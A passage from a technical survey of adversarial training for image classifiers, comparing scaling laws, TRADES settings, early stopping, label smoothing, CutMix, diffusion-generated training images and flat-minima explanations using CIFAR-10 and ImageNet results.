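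Under the formula, robust accuracy levels off at about 90% even with perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues also put human performance at about 90%, and estimate that matching it would take roughly $10^{30}$ floating-point operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 current graphics processors. Their largest training run used a little over $10^{21}$. Extrapolating across nine orders of magnitude is very speculative, and the formula describes only Wide ResNets trained by one method on one dataset. A better architecture or training method could change its constants.

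The scaling laws are more reliable as a guide to dividing a realistic compute budget between network size and number of images. Training takes about $7{,}822\,ND$ operations, compared with $6\,ND$ for a language model, partly because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image and partly because of the ten attack steps. With good images, the optimal network size and number of images grow at about the same rate, so both should increase roughly tenfold when the budget increases 100-fold. With the worst images, the same increase should go to a network about 29 times larger and only 3.5 times as many images.

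By this standard, the earlier 70-layer network was too large for the number of images it trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network less than a third of its size, and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.7% to 71.6%. A 94-layer network of width factor 16, trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.7%. Another network reached 71.7% without any original CIFAR-10 images in its training batches, so the original images contributed mainly by training the generator.

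### Attacked images that people misclassify

The predicted ceiling could come from a flaw in the formula, or from some attacked images no longer having a correct answer. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified to three members of the research team and to GPT-4. The three people's accuracy was about 64%, roughly 25 percentage points lower than on the unperturbed versions.

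They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or if one person classified it correctly with high confidence. They counted the other 727 images, about 7% of the whole test set, as invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people picked the same wrong class, so the attack had apparently produced a convincing picture of that class. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

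If people would have classified all of the remaining 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%. This is close to the ceiling from the scaling law but only weakly confirms it, because only three colleagues took part, they were not tested on the remaining images, and the attack targeted the network rather than human vision. Earlier work also found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones, so the share of invalid images may differ for other networks.

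The study also bears on the label-noise explanation of robust overfitting. For a small share of CIFAR-10 images, a perturbation of 8/255 seems to prevent people from recognizing the original object. This counters the objection that perturbed images still match their labels to a human eye. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training can also create invalid images, in which case the network would be learning from some wrong labels.

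### Current records and attempts to use less compute

In July 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 in *VanillaBench*'s copy of the RobustBench leaderboard had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. No entry in that category was newer than 2024. This network is a 94-layer Wide ResNet with a width factor of 16, modified after adversarial training with the method from *MeanSparse* (2024). Before each activation function, the method replaces feature values close to their average with the average itself, so that small changes in that range do not affect later layers.

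The architecture is the same as the 73.7% network's, so the method probably added about 1.6 points without new images. But blocking small variations also blocks the gradients that most attacks follow, so gradient masking is a reasonable concern for a gain of this size. AutoAttack's gradient-free component reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it.

Huang and colleagues tried to get more from the diffusion model instead of sampling more images. While it denoises an image, a diffusion model computes internal features that capture the image's content. They add a term to the classifier's loss that rewards it for making its own features on the attacked image, $h(x')$, similar to the diffusion model's features $h_{\text{diff}}(x)$ for the same image:

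$$L = L_{\text{adversarial}} - \lambda\,\cos\!\big(g(h(x')),\, h_{\text{diff}}(x)\big)$$

Here $g$ is a small network that translates between the two sets of features, and λ = 1.2. The diffusion model stays fixed, and the classifier doesn't need it after training.

The next table shows accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent.

| Network | Synthetic images | Epochs | Without alignment | With alignment |
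|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, 34 layers, width 10 | None | 200 | 55.27 | 57.71 |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers, width 10 | 1 million | 400 | 63.35 | 64.09 |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers, width 10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 67.31 | 67.86 |
| Vision transformer | 20 million | 500 | 66.41 | 67.68 |
| Vision transformer | 50 million | 2,000 | 71.31 | 72.03 |

With a million images, alignment gave about the same accuracy after 400 epochs as ordinary training after 800 (63.96%), though the diffusion features require some extra computation. On the Wide ResNets, the gain from alignment is much smaller with synthetic images than without them, which suggests that alignment and synthetic images partly supply the same information.

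On ImageNet at 4/255, the gains from alignment and synthetic images seem to overlap less. ConvNeXt-B, a large convolutional network that started from pretrained weights, reached 49.4% with neither method, 51.8% with alignment, 54.3% with four million synthetic images and 56.4% with both. Synthetic images therefore also help on a dataset with more than a million photographs, though the pretrained weights also came from training on outside data.

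Training only a small classifier on a fixed diffusion model's features takes much less compute than adversarial training. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) presents this as an option for people with little compute, but it gives lower clean and robust accuracy than the best adversarially trained networks. Huang and colleagues report that the robustness of such a classifier depends heavily on random noise added at test time and falls substantially when the attack averages over that noise.

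## Effects on clean accuracy

Networks trained to resist attacks usually classify unperturbed images less accurately than ordinary networks do. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. Early stopping and softened labels usually raise or lower clean accuracy by a few percentage points at most. CutMix raises it in large networks and lowers it in small ones. Of these remedies, only synthetic images recover most of the lost accuracy.

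### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Some features are useful for classifying ordinary images but easy for an attacker to reverse. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues used a simple model to argue that this makes some conflict between accuracy and robustness unavoidable. Each example in the model belongs to one of two classes, and one feature indicates the correct class 95% of the time and is too large for the attacker to change. Each of the many other features is only very weakly correlated with the correct class.

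Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other. A classifier that adds them up is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can reverse the means, making this classifier almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this model, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, no matter how much data it is trained on.

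Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues gave a different explanation in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). They showed that in linear regression without noise, too little data can cause a conflict between clean and robust accuracy even when a single model would be perfect on both clean and attacked inputs.

Suppose the correct answer is $x_1 + x_2$, and a third feature, $x_3$, is irrelevant. The only training example is (1, 0, 0), with the answer 1. The shortest weight vector that fits it is also (1, 0, 0). A model with these weights ignores $x_2$. If the features vary independently around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for $x_2$ and 3 for $x_3$, the model's average squared error on new inputs is 1.

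An attacker now changes the example to (0, 1, 1), for which the correct answer is still 1. The shortest vector that fits both versions is (1, 0.5, 0.5), and its error on new inputs is

$$0.5^2 \times 1 + 0.5^2 \times 9 = 2.5$$

Adding a correctly labelled example has made ordinary predictions worse, even though the weight vector (1, 1, 0) would predict every input correctly. This no longer happens once there are enough examples to determine all three weights.

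Unlabelled inputs can also reduce ordinary error, because they show how much each feature varies. Among the vectors that fit both versions, the trainer can choose the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the original model's. In this example, that vector is (1, 0.9, 0.1), with an error of only 0.1. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this procedure, a form of robust self-training, never increases ordinary error in their regression setting.

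The two explanations are compatible. Fragile features may limit clean accuracy, while a shortage of data keeps real networks well below that limit.

### The role of β in TRADES

In TRADES, the balance between clean accuracy and stability is set by β, the weight of the KL term in the loss. That term is smallest when an attack cannot change the network's predictions. A network that gave the same output for every image would reduce it to zero, so only the cross-entropy on clean images keeps the predictions accurate. Ordinary PGD training has no such setting because its loss contains only perturbed images.

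Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, which falls to 0.7 under attack. Its cross-entropy is 0.11 and its KL term is 0.12. A second network that relies less on fragile features might give a probability of 0.7, falling to 0.6 under attack, so its two terms would be 0.36 and 0.02. The first network has the lower total loss when the KL term is weighted by β = 2 (0.34 compared with 0.40), but the second does when β = 5 (0.46 compared with 0.69). Both networks classify this image correctly, but on a more ambiguous image, relying less on the fragile features can make the prediction wrong.

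*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* varied β for a 28-layer Wide ResNet with width factor 10, trained on CIFAR-10 and a million generated images. At β = 2, clean accuracy was 92.5% and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 62.3%. Raising β to 5 lowered clean accuracy to 91.1% and raised robust accuracy to 63.4%. Raising it to 8 lowered both, to 90.3% and 63.2%.

Raising β above 5 reduced clean accuracy by a further 0.9 points with no clear gain in robust accuracy. That loss is about six times the standard deviation between repeated runs, while the change in robust accuracy is close to its normal variation. In the original TRADES experiments, which did not use generated images, a larger β made networks more robust. The best value also depends on the dataset, and the paper used 6 for SVHN and 8 for TinyImageNet.

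### The most robust checkpoint and the most accurate one

Early stopping keeps the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy, which may not have the highest clean accuracy. The table shows clean accuracy (%) in Rice and colleagues' experiments. The final figures are averages over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Training | Most robust checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Effect of stopping early |
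|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | PGD | 89.8 | 90.0 | −0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | PGD | 86.1 | 86.6 | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | TRADES | 84.1 | 85.0 | −0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | PGD | 88.7 | 89.0 | −0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | PGD | 52.7 | 54.1 | −1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | PGD | 62.5 | 60.1 | +2.4 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | PGD | 63.0 | 49.5 | +13.5 |

The two CIFAR-10 rows for ℓ∞ come from 28-layer Wide ResNets, the ImageNet row from a 50-layer ResNet, and the others from pre-activation ResNet-18s.

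On the smaller datasets, early stopping usually lowers clean accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 points. The large gain on ImageNet comes from the unstable extended run described earlier, in which clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.3 points over the last five epochs, so it is weak evidence about normal training.

Wu and colleagues made the same comparison for a ResNet-18 trained with one-hot labels and an ℓ∞ perturbation bound of 8/255. The two rows for each dataset differ only in the loss.

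| Dataset | Training | Most robust checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Effect of stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 82.52 | 83.77 | −1.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 82.95 | 82.42 | +0.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 55.81 | 56.58 | −0.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 56.37 | 56.01 | +0.36 |
| TinyImageNet | PGD | 45.87 | 49.35 | −3.48 |
| TinyImageNet | TRADES | 48.49 | 47.62 | +0.87 |

Whether the cost is acceptable depends on how often attacks occur. If stopping early loses $c$ points of clean accuracy and gains $g$ points of robust accuracy, it raises overall accuracy when the share of attacked images exceeds

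$$\frac{c}{c+g}$$

For the CIFAR-10 network that Rice and colleagues trained with PGD, $c$ is 0.5 and $g$ is 8.2, so early stopping is the better choice if an attacker perturbs more than about 6% of the images. For the TinyImageNet network trained with PGD, $c$ is 3.5 and $g$ is 2.2, so the threshold is 61%, and the final checkpoint is better for someone who expects attacks to be rare.

### Loss, averaging and schedule

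*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* reports that early stopping raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.2 points. Without generated images, its 28-layer Wide ResNet reached 84.4% at the most robust epoch, the 86th of 400, and 82.2% at the end. Rice and colleagues had lost 0.5 points by stopping early with a network of the same depth and width. The newer run used TRADES instead of PGD training, averaged the weights, and lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve instead of in steps.

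The results of Wu and colleagues suggest that the effect of early stopping on clean accuracy depends on the training loss. On all three datasets, early stopping lowered clean accuracy with PGD training but raised it slightly with TRADES. A possible reason is that TRADES trains directly on unperturbed images, so its clean accuracy has less room to improve in the late epochs. PGD training uses only perturbed copies, so its clean accuracy may take longer to reach the same level. But the loss cannot be the whole explanation, because early stopping lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points when Rice and colleagues trained with TRADES.

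Weight averaging could contribute by improving the early checkpoint. Large training steps make the latest weights noisy, and a running average removes much of this noise before the learning rate falls. Later epochs then improve the network less. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, averaging raised the clean accuracy of the ResNet-18's most robust checkpoint on CIFAR-10 from 82.5% to 83.7%, almost the same as at the end of training without averaging. But it lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points on CIFAR-100 and by 1.7 points for a 34-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. Averaging may also change which epoch is most robust, so its effect on clean accuracy is hard to predict.

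The learning-rate schedule could matter because, with stepwise cuts, robust accuracy peaks almost immediately after the first cut, when clean accuracy may still be rising. A cosine schedule has no sudden cut, so robust and clean accuracy may peak closer together. Training length seems less important, since doubling it from 400 to 800 epochs left final clean accuracy at 82.2%.

None of these differences is necessary for a gain. On CIFAR-100, Rice and colleagues used PGD training, stepwise cuts and no averaging under both threat models, yet stopping early lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points under ℓ∞ and raised it by 2.4 under ℓ2. The 2.2-point gain on CIFAR-10 probably has several causes, and separating them would require changing one setting at a time. Until then, a trainer can record the clean accuracy of every saved checkpoint, which takes far less computation than attacking the validation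 images.

### Softened labels

Uniform label smoothing has little effect on clean accuracy. It changed clean accuracy by at most about 0.2 points in Pang and colleagues' experiments without extra data, but raised it by 0.7 points in a later experiment with generated images.

The annealed self-distillation of Wu and colleagues affects clean accuracy less consistently. With PGD training, it changed the clean accuracy of the ResNet-18's most robust checkpoint by −0.1 points on CIFAR-10, +0.3 on CIFAR-100 and +2.3 on TinyImageNet. With TRADES, the changes were +0.5, +0.2 and +3.3. On a 34-layer Wide ResNet of width factor 10 trained with PGD, they were −0.5, −1.4 and +2.4. Wu and colleagues suggest that the losses on this larger network came from reusing the ResNet-18's label settings.

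Self-distillation can also widen the difference between the most robust and the most accurate checkpoint. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.4% at the most robust checkpoint to 85.1% at the end, while robust accuracy declined. This increase was twice as large as with one-hot labels.

A remedy that raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy may only have traded one for the other, as a larger β in TRADES would. To test for this, Wu and colleagues varied β with self-distilled labels and with one-hot labels. The self-distilled labels gave a better combination of clean and robust accuracy, so they improve the trade-off itself, at least on the network tested. Their small effect on clean accuracy at a single β therefore understates their benefit.

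### Augmentation and the size of the network

The effect of CutMix on clean accuracy depends heavily on the network. The table below gives the clean accuracy, in per cent, of networks that Rebuffi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and weight averaging at 8/255.

| Network | Pad-and-crop | CutMix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12 | 80.57 | −2.55 |
| ResNet-34 | 84.68 | 83.35 | −1.33 |
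| Wide ResNet, 28 layers, width 10 | 84.32 | 86.09 | +1.77 |
| Wide ResNet, 34 layers, width 10 | 84.89 | 86.18 | +1.29 |
| Wide ResNet, 34 layers, width 20 | 85.80 | 87.80 | +2.00 |
| Wide ResNet, 70 layers, width 16 | 86.02 | 87.25 | +1.23 |

The likely cause of the losses is underfitting, which occurs when a network cannot fit even its training images well. Adversarial training makes this more likely because the network has to correctly classify both each image and every permitted perturbation of it. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, compared with 36 million in the 28-layer Wide ResNet and 267 million in the 70-layer one. The large networks have enough capacity to learn the variety that CutMix adds, so CutMix mainly stops them from memorising the training images.

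If this explanation is right, CutMix should also lower the ResNet-18's accuracy on its own training images. CutMix still raised robust test accuracy by 1.8 points, so the small network did learn something useful from the mixed images. But it lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points, a trade-off no better than that of raising β from 2 to 5 in the sweep described above. Although the comparison is rough because the networks and training data differ, it suggests trying a different β before adding hard augmentation to a small network.

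CutMix also improves the clean accuracy of large networks on other datasets. With the 28-layer Wide ResNet at 8/255, it raised accuracy from 59.1% to 63.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 92.9% to 94.5% on SVHN, but only from 53.3% to 53.7% on TinyImageNet. The 70-layer network gained 6.1 points on CIFAR-100. Preventing memorisation may help so much on CIFAR-100 because the dataset has only 500 training images per class.

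### Synthetic images raise both accuracies

Synthetic images increase clean accuracy much more than the other remedies do. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, the 28-layer Wide ResNet had 82.6% clean accuracy after 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 without generated images, 87.5% with 100,000, 90.6% with 500,000, and 91.2% with 50 million. As with robust accuracy, nearly all of the improvement came from the first 500,000 images.

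With enough generated images, choosing a checkpoint also no longer requires trading clean accuracy for robustness. In runs of 400 to 2,400 epochs with 20 million generated images, clean accuracy at the most robust epoch and at the final epoch never differed by more than 0.2 percentage points.

Sehwag and colleagues also found that clean and robust accuracy rose together on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A ResNet-18 trained with images from a diffusion model reached 84.6% clean accuracy, compared with 82.0% for a TRADES baseline, and gained 7.0 points under AutoAttack. For a 34-layer Wide ResNet with width factor 10, clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.0%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 7.5 points.

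How much clean accuracy rises depends on the baseline. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, it rose from 82.4% with ordinary adversarial training to 84.8%. With a stronger TRADES baseline, it stayed at 86.1%, while robust accuracy rose by 1.5 points. On a version of ImageNet with 64-by-64 images and a perturbation limit of 2/255, synthetic images raised both accuracies by just 0.3 points.

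Synthetic images can also raise clean accuracy without raising robust accuracy. When Sehwag and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network, the Wide ResNet's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.0%, still 1.1 points above the baseline. Its robust accuracy was 52.5%, slightly below the baseline's 53.1%.

Reliable labels seem to matter especially for clean accuracy. With a million images from the newer diffusion model, class-conditional images gave 91.1% clean accuracy and unconditional images with pseudo-labels gave 89.8%. This 1.4-point difference is larger than the 0.9-point difference in robust accuracy, though better image quality may explain part of both.

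### How much of the conflict is a shortage of data

If the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy were entirely inherent, more training images could not bring a robust network's clean accuracy close to that of an ordinary network. The clean accuracies in the next table, given in per cent, are a test of this for Wide ResNets with 28 layers and width factor 10. The figures without generated images come from Rebuffi and colleagues, who used pad-and-crop, and the others come from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*.

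| Dataset and limit | Ordinary training | Adversarial, no generated images | Adversarial, 1 million | Adversarial, 20 or 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 96.15 | 84.32 | 91.12 | 92.44 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 96.15 | 88.60 | 93.76 | 95.16 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 80.47 | 59.05 | 68.06 | 72.58 |

The last column comes from runs of 1,600 to 2,400 epochs, with 20 million generated images in the first row and 50 million in the other two. These runs closed 69% of the clean accuracy gap between adversarial training without generated images and ordinary training in the first row, 87% in the second and 63% in the third. Most of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training on these datasets was therefore avoidable. The generators had learned only from the original training sets, so the improvement required no new photographs. This strongly supports the view of Raghunathan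 and colleagues that too little data causes much of the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy, although longer training must also have contributed. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* describes settings where more data lowers clean accuracy, but that evidently does not happen on these image datasets.

The remaining differences of 1.0 to 7.9 points could have several causes. One is limited network capacity. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the 70-layer Wide ResNet reached 93.3% after training on 50 million images, slightly more than the smaller network. Another possible cause is that the perturbation limit allows an attacker to change the true class of some images. Bartoldson and colleagues found attacked CIFAR-10 images that most people assigned to the same wrong class as the network. A network that resisted those attacks would have to contradict human judgement, and it might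 also misclassify real photographs that resemble the attacked images. Part of the loss in clean accuracy would then be unavoidable at 8/255.

The ordinary networks in the table also trained without generated images. Such images might improve their clean accuracy, in which case the true gap is larger than the table shows. It would be fairer to compare ordinary and robust networks of the same size trained on the same generated images, and to keep increasing both network size and the number of images. If the difference in clean accuracy levelled off above zero, that would be good evidence of an inherent conflict between clean accuracy and robustness.

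## The remedies compared and combined

A remedy's measured gain depends on the training settings, the network, the attack and the choice of checkpoint. These differ between papers, so readers can't rank remedies by their published gains or add the gains together. In the few experiments that test several remedies in one set-up, extra images give much larger gains than the other remedies, and augmentation and label smoothing add little once a network trains on enough generated images.

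### Settings that matter as much as the remedies

The usual baseline on CIFAR-10 is the best checkpoint of an 18-layer residual network trained with PGD at 8/255. Wu and colleagues reported an AutoAttack accuracy for this baseline that was 1.5 points higher than the one Dong and colleagues reported. That difference is twice the gain Pang and colleagues got from label smoothing on a network of this size.

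Weight decay can make a much larger difference. When Pang and colleagues raised it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 on a 34-layer Wide ResNet of width factor 10, the best checkpoint's robust accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 49.5% to 56.6%. Of the 21 published methods they surveyed, four used 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256, and training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs.

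Such differences can reverse a ranking. On this Wide ResNet, TRADES reached 51.5% under AutoAttack with the weight decay from its original code, 0.0002, while PGD training with the settings of Rice and colleagues, including a weight decay of 0.0005, reached 52.2%. When both methods used 0.0005, TRADES led by 53.8% to 52.2%. The small lead that Rice and colleagues found for PGD training over TRADES may therefore have come partly from weight decay.

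The choice of evaluation attack can also hide a loss of robustness. Pang and colleagues tested a method that weakens the training attack by stopping it soon after the network misclassifies the image. On a ResNet-18, one version raised clean accuracy by 4.0 points and lowered robust accuracy under ten-step PGD by only 0.4 points. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy fell by 2.5 points, from 48.5% to 46.0%.

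### Many regularisers in one set-up

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, avoided many of these problems by changing one part of a common recipe at a time. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs with seven-step PGD at 8/255. They used 500 test images to choose the best checkpoint and 1,000 others to measure accuracy under AutoAttack.

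The table gives the results in per cent. The last column shows how much the loss on attacked test images rises when the final checkpoint's weights change at random, so lower values mean a flatter minimum.

| Change to the baseline | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Gap | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 37.2 | 8.2 | 1.21 |
| Weight averaging | 47.0 | 40.0 | 7.0 | 1.28 |
| Label smoothing, strength 0.3 | 46.0 | 38.8 | 7.2 | 0.65 |
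| Label noise, strength 0.3 | 44.5 | 43.8 | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| AutoAugment with Cutout | 46.5 | 46.0 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 46.4 | 45.7 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Entropy-SGD | 43.1 | 41.4 | 1.7 | 0.28 |
| Extra photographs | 51.1 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 0.32 |

Label noise gives random labels to 30% of the images in each batch. Adversarial weight perturbation shifts the weights in a direction that increases the loss before computing each update. Entropy-SGD is an optimiser that favours wide regions of low loss. The extra photographs are the pseudo-labelled images that Carmon and colleagues collected.

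Early stopping alone recovers 8.2 points. Only the extra photographs clearly improve on that, raising the best checkpoint's score 5.7 points above the baseline's. The other methods change the best checkpoint's score by between −2.3 and +1.6 points. Differences of a point or less are unreliable on 1,000 test images, so the ranking of weight averaging, AutoAugment and label smoothing is uncertain.

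The remedies rank very differently at the final checkpoint than at the best checkpoint. AutoAugment gains 8.8 points at the final checkpoint but only 1.1 at the best. Label noise ends 5.0 points above label smoothing, but its best checkpoint is 1.5 points below label smoothing's. The two methods train towards similar labels on average, but a network can fit a smoothed label exactly, while a random label changes between epochs. At the end of training, robust accuracy on the training images was 92.0% with label smoothing and 70.0% with label noise.

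Even this study is unclear about an important setting, the baseline's weight decay. The text gives it as 0.005, but the results list 0.005 as a separate setting with a final accuracy of 40.6%. The baseline probably used 0.0005.

### Flat minima as an explanation

Training on a finite set of images finds weights that suit those images, and the best weights for new images are usually slightly different. If the minimum is flat, a small difference in the weights barely changes the loss, so the network should also do well on new images. Stutz and colleagues tested whether this explains the gains from different remedies. They measured flatness as

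$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(w+\nu,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big] - \max_{\delta \in S} L(w,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

averaged over test images. Here $w$ is the network's weights and $\nu$ is a random change to them, which in each layer can be up to half as long as that layer's weight vector. The attack runs again after every change to the weights. For the baseline, the loss on attacked images was 3.91 and rose by 1.21. With the extra photographs, it was 1.18 and rose by only 0.32.

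Setting the limit relative to each layer keeps rescaled weights from distorting the measure of sharpness. When batch normalisation follows a layer, doubling that layer's weights leaves the network's predictions almost unchanged, because the normalisation cancels the scaling. But the doubling reduced a common measure of sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, from 1,990 to 505, while the measure of Stutz and colleagues hardly changed.

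Across all the networks tested, this measure had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss on attacked test images, compared with only 0.54 for a version based on the most harmful small change to the weights. During baseline training, the minimum became sharper as the network overfitted, so early stopping also selects a flatter minimum.

Part of the stronger correlation probably comes from confidence. A network with very large output scores has a high loss when it is wrong, and a change to its weights can shift those scores a lot. The loss and the flatness measure therefore both rise with the network's confidence, whatever its accuracy. Label smoothing at 0.3 lowered the loss on attacked images from 3.91 to 2.12 and nearly halved the flatness measure, but raised final robust accuracy by only 1.6 points. Stutz and colleagues note that a uniform guess among ten classes has a loss of about 2.3, and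 that reductions in loss above that level mostly reflect less confidence in wrong answers.

The table contains other exceptions. Entropy-SGD found the flattest minimum, but its final checkpoint was 4.6 points less robust than AutoAugment's. Weight averaging made the final checkpoint 2.8 points more robust without making it flatter. This is evidence against the suggestion that averaging works by finding flatter regions, at least when the average covers about one epoch.

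A stronger test is to encourage flatness directly and see whether robustness improves. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, did this with vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They derived an upper bound on the robust test loss that includes the total curvature of the training loss, and added a penalty on the curvature of the last layer. In ordinary adversarial training, the penalty for an attacked image is proportional to

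$$\|h\|^2\Big(1-\sum_k p_k^2\Big)$$

where $h$ is the vector of features entering the last layer and $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. They report a gain of 2.7 points in robust accuracy over the best baseline on ImageNet, and results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that match or beat the best baseline.

This supports a causal role for flatness but does not separate its effect from others. The network can also reduce the penalty by shrinking its features or making more confident predictions, and either could affect robustness in other ways. Flatness is therefore a useful sign that a network has not overfitted, and encouraging it can help, but it does not explain why some remedies work better than others.

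### What still helps with a million generated images

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* tested data augmentation and label smoothing on networks trained with a million generated images. Each run trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet of width factor 10 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, using TRADES at 8/255 and weight averaging. The default recipe used pad-and-crop with horizontal flips and label smoothing of 0.1. The table shows how changing one of these settings affected accuracy under AutoAttack.

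| Setting | Robust accuracy (%) | Difference from default |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 63.35 | – |
| Cutout | 63.30 | −0.05 |
| IDBH | 63.24 | −0.11 |
| RandAugment | 63.12 | −0.23 |
| AutoAugment | 62.86 | −0.49 |
| CutMix | 62.81 | −0.54 |
| No label smoothing | 62.83 | −0.52 |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | 63.27 | −0.08 |
| Label smoothing of 0.3 | 63.12 | −0.23 |
| Label smoothing of 0.4 | 62.87 | −0.48 |

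None of the augmentations beats pad-and-crop. Smoothing of 0.1 adds 0.5 points over one-hot labels, and smoothing of 0.4 adds almost nothing.

Five runs of the default recipe had a standard deviation of 0.12 points. Because both runs vary, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.17. The losses from CutMix and AutoAugment and the gain from light smoothing are about three times that, so they are probably real. The results for Cutout and IDBH are indistinguishable from the default, and the loss from RandAugment could easily be chance.

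Five runs give only a rough estimate of the deviation, though, and the true value could be twice as large. The deviation also excludes chance variation in which images are in the test set. If two networks disagree on a tenth of 10,000 test images, that variation adds a standard error of about 0.3 points to the difference between their scores. A half-point gain on this test set may therefore be smaller or larger on new images.

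Unreported settings can affect accuracy more than either kind of chance. The paper reports 64.05% accuracy under AutoAttack in its comparison of dataset sizes and 65.21% in its comparison of batch sizes, for what seems to be the same recipe of five million generated images, a batch size of 512 and 400 epochs. The share of original images in each batch may have differed, but this changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points in a separate test. The unexplained difference is about twice the benefit of label smoothing.

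With generated images, raising the batch size from 128 to 2,048 increased robust accuracy from 63.9% to 65.5%, three times the gain from label smoothing. When Pang and colleagues trained a 34-layer Wide ResNet without extra images, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 reduced its accuracy under ten-step PGD from 56.6% to 50.2%, although adjusting the learning rate recovered most of the loss. Settings tuned without generated images may therefore be wrong for training with them.

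CutMix had added 3.1 points to the same architecture when Rebuffi and colleagues trained it without extra images. Gowal and colleagues had reported that CutMix works alongside generated images, so the slight harm it did here may depend on the implementation. Every run in the table used weight averaging, so this experiment cannot show how much averaging still contributes.

### Why the gains overlap

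Robust accuracy on the training images helps explain these results. In the experiments of Stutz and colleagues, the baseline ended with 89.3% on training images and 37.2% on test images, a difference of 52 points. AutoAugment brought the two figures to 52.1% and 46.0%, and the extra photographs brought them to 56.8% and 51.1%.

Both remedies made it much harder to memorise individual images. The baseline had memorised so much that giving up 30 or 40 points of training accuracy was worthwhile. After training with the extra photographs, the gap between training and test accuracy is only 5.7 points. Closing that gap with another regulariser can raise test accuracy by at most 5.7 points, and the regulariser will probably lower training accuracy as well. CutMix likewise makes learning harder for a network already trained on a million generated images, which has little memorisation left to prevent.

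The network also reached higher training accuracy with the photographs than with AutoAugment, without a wider gap between training and test accuracy. The photographs probably helped because they add new examples of each class, whereas AutoAugment only alters existing ones.

The gains from two remedies overlap less when the remedies correct different weaknesses. In Li and Spratling's experiments with a pre-activation ResNet-18, weight averaging alone raised the best checkpoint's robust accuracy by 1.0 point, the weak variant of the IDBH data augmentation alone raised it by 2.1, and the two together raised it by 3.5. IDBH slows memorisation, which leaves more good checkpoints for weight averaging to combine.

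The benefits of label smoothing and the Softplus activation function overlapped more, since smoothing improved Pang and colleagues' networks less once they used Softplus. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) reports a similar overlap in image classification, where adjusting label confidence to the strength of an augmentation helped mainly when a single transformation dominated.

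Remedies that change a network in different ways can still correct many of the same mistakes, so their gains may overlap. Huang and colleagues found that synthetic images lead a classifier to use features that occupy few dimensions, while alignment with a diffusion model's features leads it to use more of the available dimensions. They call the two methods complementary, but alignment added much less to the Wide ResNets that already trained on synthetic images.

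### A small network without a generator

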